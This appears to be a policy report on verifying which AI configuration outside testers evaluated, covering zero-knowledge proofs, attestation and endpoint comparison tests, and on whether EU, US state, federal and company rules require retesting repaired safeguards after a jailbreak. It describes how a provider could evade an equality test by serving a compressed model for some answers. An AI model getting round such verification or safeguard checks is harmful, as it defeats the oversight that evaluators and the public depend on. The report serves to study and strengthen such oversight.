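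Producing the proofs takes a lot of resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduces a faster system and also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which has handled a far larger model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports the resources FlashProve requires.

| System | Model size in parameters | Time to produce a proof |
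|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 249 to 341 times as long as running the model |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as a server takes to read the same text |

The comparisons are rough because the systems prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply, whereas FlashProve by default checks only the next token. Sable also doesn't hide the weights as FlashProve does, and about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model. Another approach is to prove only a sample of the model's layers, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one such run on Llama-2-70B.

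These costs rule out proving every conversation with a popular product, but they may be acceptable for a retest. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token conversation, so proving 1,000 of them would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip and cost $64. Proofs for a frontier model or for long agentic attacks would cost much more, but a developer could still afford to prove a few hundred important test cases.

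A more awkward problem is that the proofs usually cover a slightly different model from the one in use. Commercial systems use arithmetic with rounding that can vary from run to run, but a proof needs exact whole numbers. Sable and FlashProve therefore use a whole-number version of the model in their proofs. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and FlashProve's does so a little over 90% of the time. If a safeguard's score is close to the blocking threshold, one version might block a request that the other allows.

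Song proposes to prove the model in the form customers use. FlashProve-Next would commit the developer to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words, which make up a good part of a configuration. It checks random samples of the computation, and with its default settings it could accept a response even if almost half the computation was wrong. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, which would make nearly all the computation wrong.

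A missing safeguard is a much smaller change, and the first version of FlashProve-Next leaves out external classifiers. The developer could prove that the right model had answered, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the classifiers were on.

### Comparing the answers of two endpoints

Evaluators can also ignore the machinery and compare what two endpoints return. This needs no special hardware and, once the product is public, little help from the developer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave both endpoints the same 25 prompts, fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collected about ten answers to each. They then calculated:

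difference = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

A and B are the two sets of answers, and similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the endpoints run the same model, answers from A should resemble answers from B as much as they resemble each other, so the result should be close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

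The test typically detected changes such as compressed weights or added watermarks 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Cai and colleagues later showed that a dishonest provider could evade the test by using a compressed model for only some of its answers. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. They also found that honest providers could fail because different serving software produces somewhat different text. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on companies that resell access to GPT models, and cautions that passing it doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model.

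Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and are much more revealing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to detect a single step of extra training, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

A comparison of safeguards would need borderline security requests, because continuing a Wikipedia article shouldn't trigger a cyber classifier. Suppose the test version blocks 50% of these requests and the product blocks 40%. With separate random sets of prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, testers would need about 385 prompts per endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,560 if the gap were 5 points. Sending both endpoints the same prompts should reduce these numbers if the safeguards respond consistently.

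This comparison covers the whole product, including services that nobody has attested. But finding no difference doesn't prove the configurations match, since they could still differ in how they handle an unusual attack that matters.

### Which changes matter?

A new hash doesn't show whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in a policy file alters its hash just as much as deleting a rule does.

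A statistical test can be more selective. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that used 80 samples and flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time. It flagged a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, only 8% of the time. But it also flagged a large change in the same model's reasoning effort 61% of the time. A customer worried about a secret model swap would consider that a false alarm, but a safeguard tester might want to know about the change, because a model that reasons for longer may respond differently to an attack.

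The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. In the manifest example, the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.70. If the attack the developer had fixed scored 0.65, the old threshold blocked it and the new one lets it through. Ordinary users might hardly notice the change, and a comparison of a few hundred answers could miss it.

A sensible rule would therefore depend on which component changed. After any change to the checkpoint, classifiers, thresholds, policy, prompts, routing or account rules, the developer would rerun the reported attacks and a set of harmless requests. For a new chip driver or a reworded notice, a line in the manifest would usually be enough. The developer and evaluator should agree before the test on which changes require a rerun, so that the developer can't declare a change unimportant after seeing its effect.

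Attestation can make some changes to a model easier to accept. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can compress a model and sign a statement linking the compressed model's hash to the original's. The evaluator then knows that the agreed compression was the only change to the weights, but would still have to test whether the compressed model refuses the same requests.

### How close has anyone come?

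No published trial covers a frontier product's trained refusals, classifiers, monitors, account rules and routing together. The Gemini trial used a proprietary model, but Trask and colleagues don't mention any classifiers or monitors around it. Jin and colleagues attested a guardrail but not the models behind it, and the largest zero-knowledge proofs cover a model without its safeguards.

Developers already have some of the parts needed to prove which configuration was tested. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how customers of one of the company's encrypted products can check which code is running before they send any data. In 2025, Anthropic published a design for running models in enclaves with signed attestation, although noze quotes the company as saying "we're still early in this work".

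Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay enclave testing more than computing overhead does. Manifests require much less of both. A developer could have its systems generate and sign a manifest for both the test version and the product, and testers could compare how the two versions treat borderline requests. This would probably catch a missing classifier or an outdated policy file, though it wouldn't stop a developer determined to cheat. The developer could do it without waiting for attestation of the full stack.

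## Do laws or company commitments require a retest?

A developer that changes its safeguards after an outside test can usually release the new version without anyone outside the company checking it. No American law on frontier AI requires a retest. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, but it could lead to one only if the developer itself judges the risk unacceptable.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Must an outsider check changed safeguards before release? |
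|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Probably, if the developer judged the risk unacceptable before the change |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Unclear; it would set up evaluations |
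| MONITOR Act | Bill | Possibly, as a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly, by government evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's own framework | Company policy | Only if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, and a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the Code, lists large-scale cyberattacks among four risks that every signatory must assess.

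A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Independent outside evaluators must take part, with adequate access and time, and the evaluations must test how well the safeguards work, "including under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking.

The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is no more capable than one it has already assessed and has no known weakness that would materially raise the risk. It can also do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

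None of this mentions a retest. But if the assessment shows an unacceptable risk, the company must add safeguards and analyse the risk again before going ahead. That second analysis includes model evaluations, and the rule on outside evaluators applies to those too.

If OpenAI had concluded in April that UK AISI's jailbreak made GPT-5.5's cyber risk unacceptable, the Code would in effect have required a retest. OpenAI would have had to strengthen the safeguards and evaluate them again, with outsiders involved.

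OpenAI would have had two ways to avoid a retest. The company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, so it could have argued that monitoring and account bans kept the risk low enough even with the jailbreak, which would have made the updates an optional improvement. It could also have pointed out that signatories needn't repeat parts of an assessment that are "still appropriate", but that would have been a poor argument because UK AISI's first test covered safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced.

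The Code's rule for models already on the market looks more promising. Each signatory writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that this justification "has been materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the update and the full assessment behind it "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market".

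A repair would rarely trigger this rule, because companies make repairs to strengthen their justification. A developer that loosened a classifier to reduce false alarms would be more likely to need a new assessment than one that had just patched a jailbreak. This makes some sense, but a repair that the company wrongly believes is an improvement would not trigger the rule either.

It is also debatable whether a new classifier counts as a change to "a model". The chapter applies to models, not the systems built around them, and many repairs change classifiers or product code but not the model's weights. But signatories are also expected to consider the surrounding software, because it can affect how well safeguards work, and to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. Both are reasons to count the classifier.

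Even without a retest, the AI Office should learn a good deal from the Model Report, which has to describe the versions on the market, how their safeguards differ, what access outside evaluators had, and, after an update, what changed and why. This is fairly close to a configuration manifest, although the public doesn't necessarily see it. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later, so regulators might not learn of a failed outside check until three weeks after customers started using the product.

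The Code is stronger on testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version, unless that version counts as similarly safe to an earlier model. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator with this access could replay an old attack on the public product and publish the result, but nobody is required to.

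The AI Act allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office needed many more staff, and called for 100 in its AI safety unit alone. The retest depends on whether the company considers a risk acceptable, and a small office would struggle to challenge that judgment.

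### California and New York

American states have mostly chosen disclosure over testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks.

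OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 already gave this kind of information, including the failed check of the final configuration. A developer can therefore admit that nobody outside has checked a fix, satisfy the disclosure rule and release the model the same day. A later change to a classifier's threshold might not require a new report, since it probably wouldn't make the model "substantially modified".

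Disclosure still has some value because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have outside confirmation would be taking a legal risk.

The law could also make a voluntary promise binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised in its framework to have every repaired safeguard retested, California could enforce that promise. But a company worried about fines has a reason to promise as little as possible.

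New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it in December 2025, closely follows California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with both laws and finds the same features in each, such as a definition of catastrophic risk that depends on a single incident. The New York act also relies on published frameworks and disclosure, and doesn't require a retest.

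### Does an audit under the White House Accord include testing safeguards?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of oversight:

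1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes what it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent board committee that receives the findings

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

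In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on the last day of the year and release several models before the first audit was complete.

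An auditor of controls might check that the company has a written procedure for repairing jailbreaks, that staff followed it and that a manager approved the result. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 could have passed such an audit even if UK AISI's jailbreak still worked, because the auditor could have found that out only by running the jailbreak, which an audit of controls doesn't require.

The accord's wording allows real testing, because the outsider can be an "evaluator" and has to assess whether the controls work. The biological and cyber risks in the first layer also suggest that the accord covers safeguards against misuse. The December statement suggests otherwise, because its description of the controls stresses keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That concerns the model's own conduct more than a criminal's use of a jailbreak.

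Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because a narrow audit could easily have missed the GPT-5.5 gap.

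Desai also describes a new scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines an ordinary security audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are too slow to catch a faulty fix in launch week, and Anthropic changed some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the model's release. But under a quarterly schedule, GPT-5.5's safeguards would at least have been due for a retest by the end of July.

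### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wrote that the bill would also take precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing. That could have stopped a state from requiring retests even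 if Congress didn't. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it also sets no binding federal safety standards.

Audits under such a law could face a problem that *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) raises about the July bill. Oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives in the autumn can't establish which configuration a tester had in April unless someone recorded it then.

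Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator with this power could refuse approval until somebody had tested the final safeguards. But if the approval covered only the model and not its configuration, the developer could later change the classifiers without asking again.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. For a retest, they could work on the launch system itself, so the company wouldn't have to prepare a separate version that might be the wrong one. However, evaluators would need to stay somewhat independent of the engineers they worked beside, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

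### What the companies promise

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to outside stress testing of safeguards only if OpenAI judges that the release warrants it and good testers are available. That promise doesn't cover a second test after a repair. A company could keep it even if it invited outside testers, learned that its safeguards failed, changed them and launched without a retest.

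Other developers kept similar discretion. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a company body decides whether the case for a model's safety is adequate. The framework also provides for more red-teaming after release, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures.

In a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later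 versions without clearly explaining why.

These scores measure only what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. OpenAI, for example, has let UK AISI attack its safeguards in repeated rounds of testing, which is far more than its framework requires. But a company can withdraw this voluntary access when it matters most, such as when a launch is late or a rival is about to release something better.

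Stronger promises seem feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score.

### The case for a binding retest

A developer that judges its own repair has a conflict of interest, particularly in the week before a launch. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* gives this conflict as one reason to involve outsiders, along with their different expertise. Even honest engineers at the developer may still have the blind spot that let the first attack through.

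Customers can't do the checking themselves. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest results, partly because those results depended on configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public interface. Simula found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google.

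A rule requiring retests would also keep careful companies from falling behind, because their competitors would have to wait too. Testers would no longer depend on an invitation, which governments and companies have both shown they can withhold.

### Would a retest delay urgent fixes?

Retesting every repair before installing it could do harm when the product is already in use. Suppose a jailbreak is circulating, the developer has a repair with a 70% chance of working, and a retest takes a week. If the developer waits for the result, the jailbreak works for all seven days. If the developer installs the repair immediately and testers check it during the week, the jailbreak has a 30% chance of surviving the week, so the expected exposure is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 days. Installing the repair first is better unless it breaks something else.

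The wording that lets companies skip a new assessment for repairs at least allows them to make repairs quickly. Waiting for an assessment would take about four weeks, given the Code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Delaying a launch by a week exposes no one to the jailbreak, because nobody outside the company can misuse a model that isn't available yet. The delay costs the company revenue and postpones whatever good the model would do, including for defenders. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to retest before a launch, but let them make an urgent repair to a live product first and retest soon after.

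### Are there enough evaluators?

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for pre-release assessments, argues that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency would have to delay launches or approve them without proper scrutiny.

A rough calculation suggests that retests alone wouldn't need many people. The institute counts about five frontier developers. For GPT-5.5, 114 hours of searching would have given a reasonably firm result. If each developer had six major launches a year and each launch needed a fresh search of that length, the total would be 5 × 6 × 114 = 3,420 hours a year, or about two people working full-time. If each developer changed its safeguards every week and every change needed the same search, the work would take about 17 people.

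These figures leave out preparation, reporting and separate searches for biological risks, so the real number would be several times higher. Launches also tend to come close together, and few people can break the combined safeguards on a frontier model. But this shortage of testers is a better argument against retesting every small change than against retesting at launch. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a private industry built from scratch.

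### Would developers stop improving their safeguards?

A rule meant to improve safeguards could delay better ones if any change cancels a developer's pass on an outside test. A developer that finds a way to strengthen a classifier two days after passing would be tempted to save the change until after the launch, which would leave the public with the weaker version at first.

The temptation is weaker if a small change needs only a one-day replay and testers run a fresh search only after a redesign or a repair to something they had broken. The regulator would have to define these categories in advance.

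Another possibility is to make developers pay for severe harm and let them decide how much testing they need. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the way to attach consequences to the other obligations. Liability would give a careful company a reason to ask for a retest without being ordered to. But it applies only after someone has been hurt, and a victim would have to trace a cyberattack to a failed repair. It might also discourage retests, because a bad result would prove that the company knew about the weakness.

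A badly designed mandatory rule could also defeat its purpose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, if a rule required a retest only after testers had broken the safeguards, the easiest way for a developer to avoid one would be to hire testers who weren't good enough to break anything. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have been better off in April without UK AISI as a tester. To avoid rewarding weak testing, the rule would have to require a retest of the launch configuration whatever the first test had found, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the testers.
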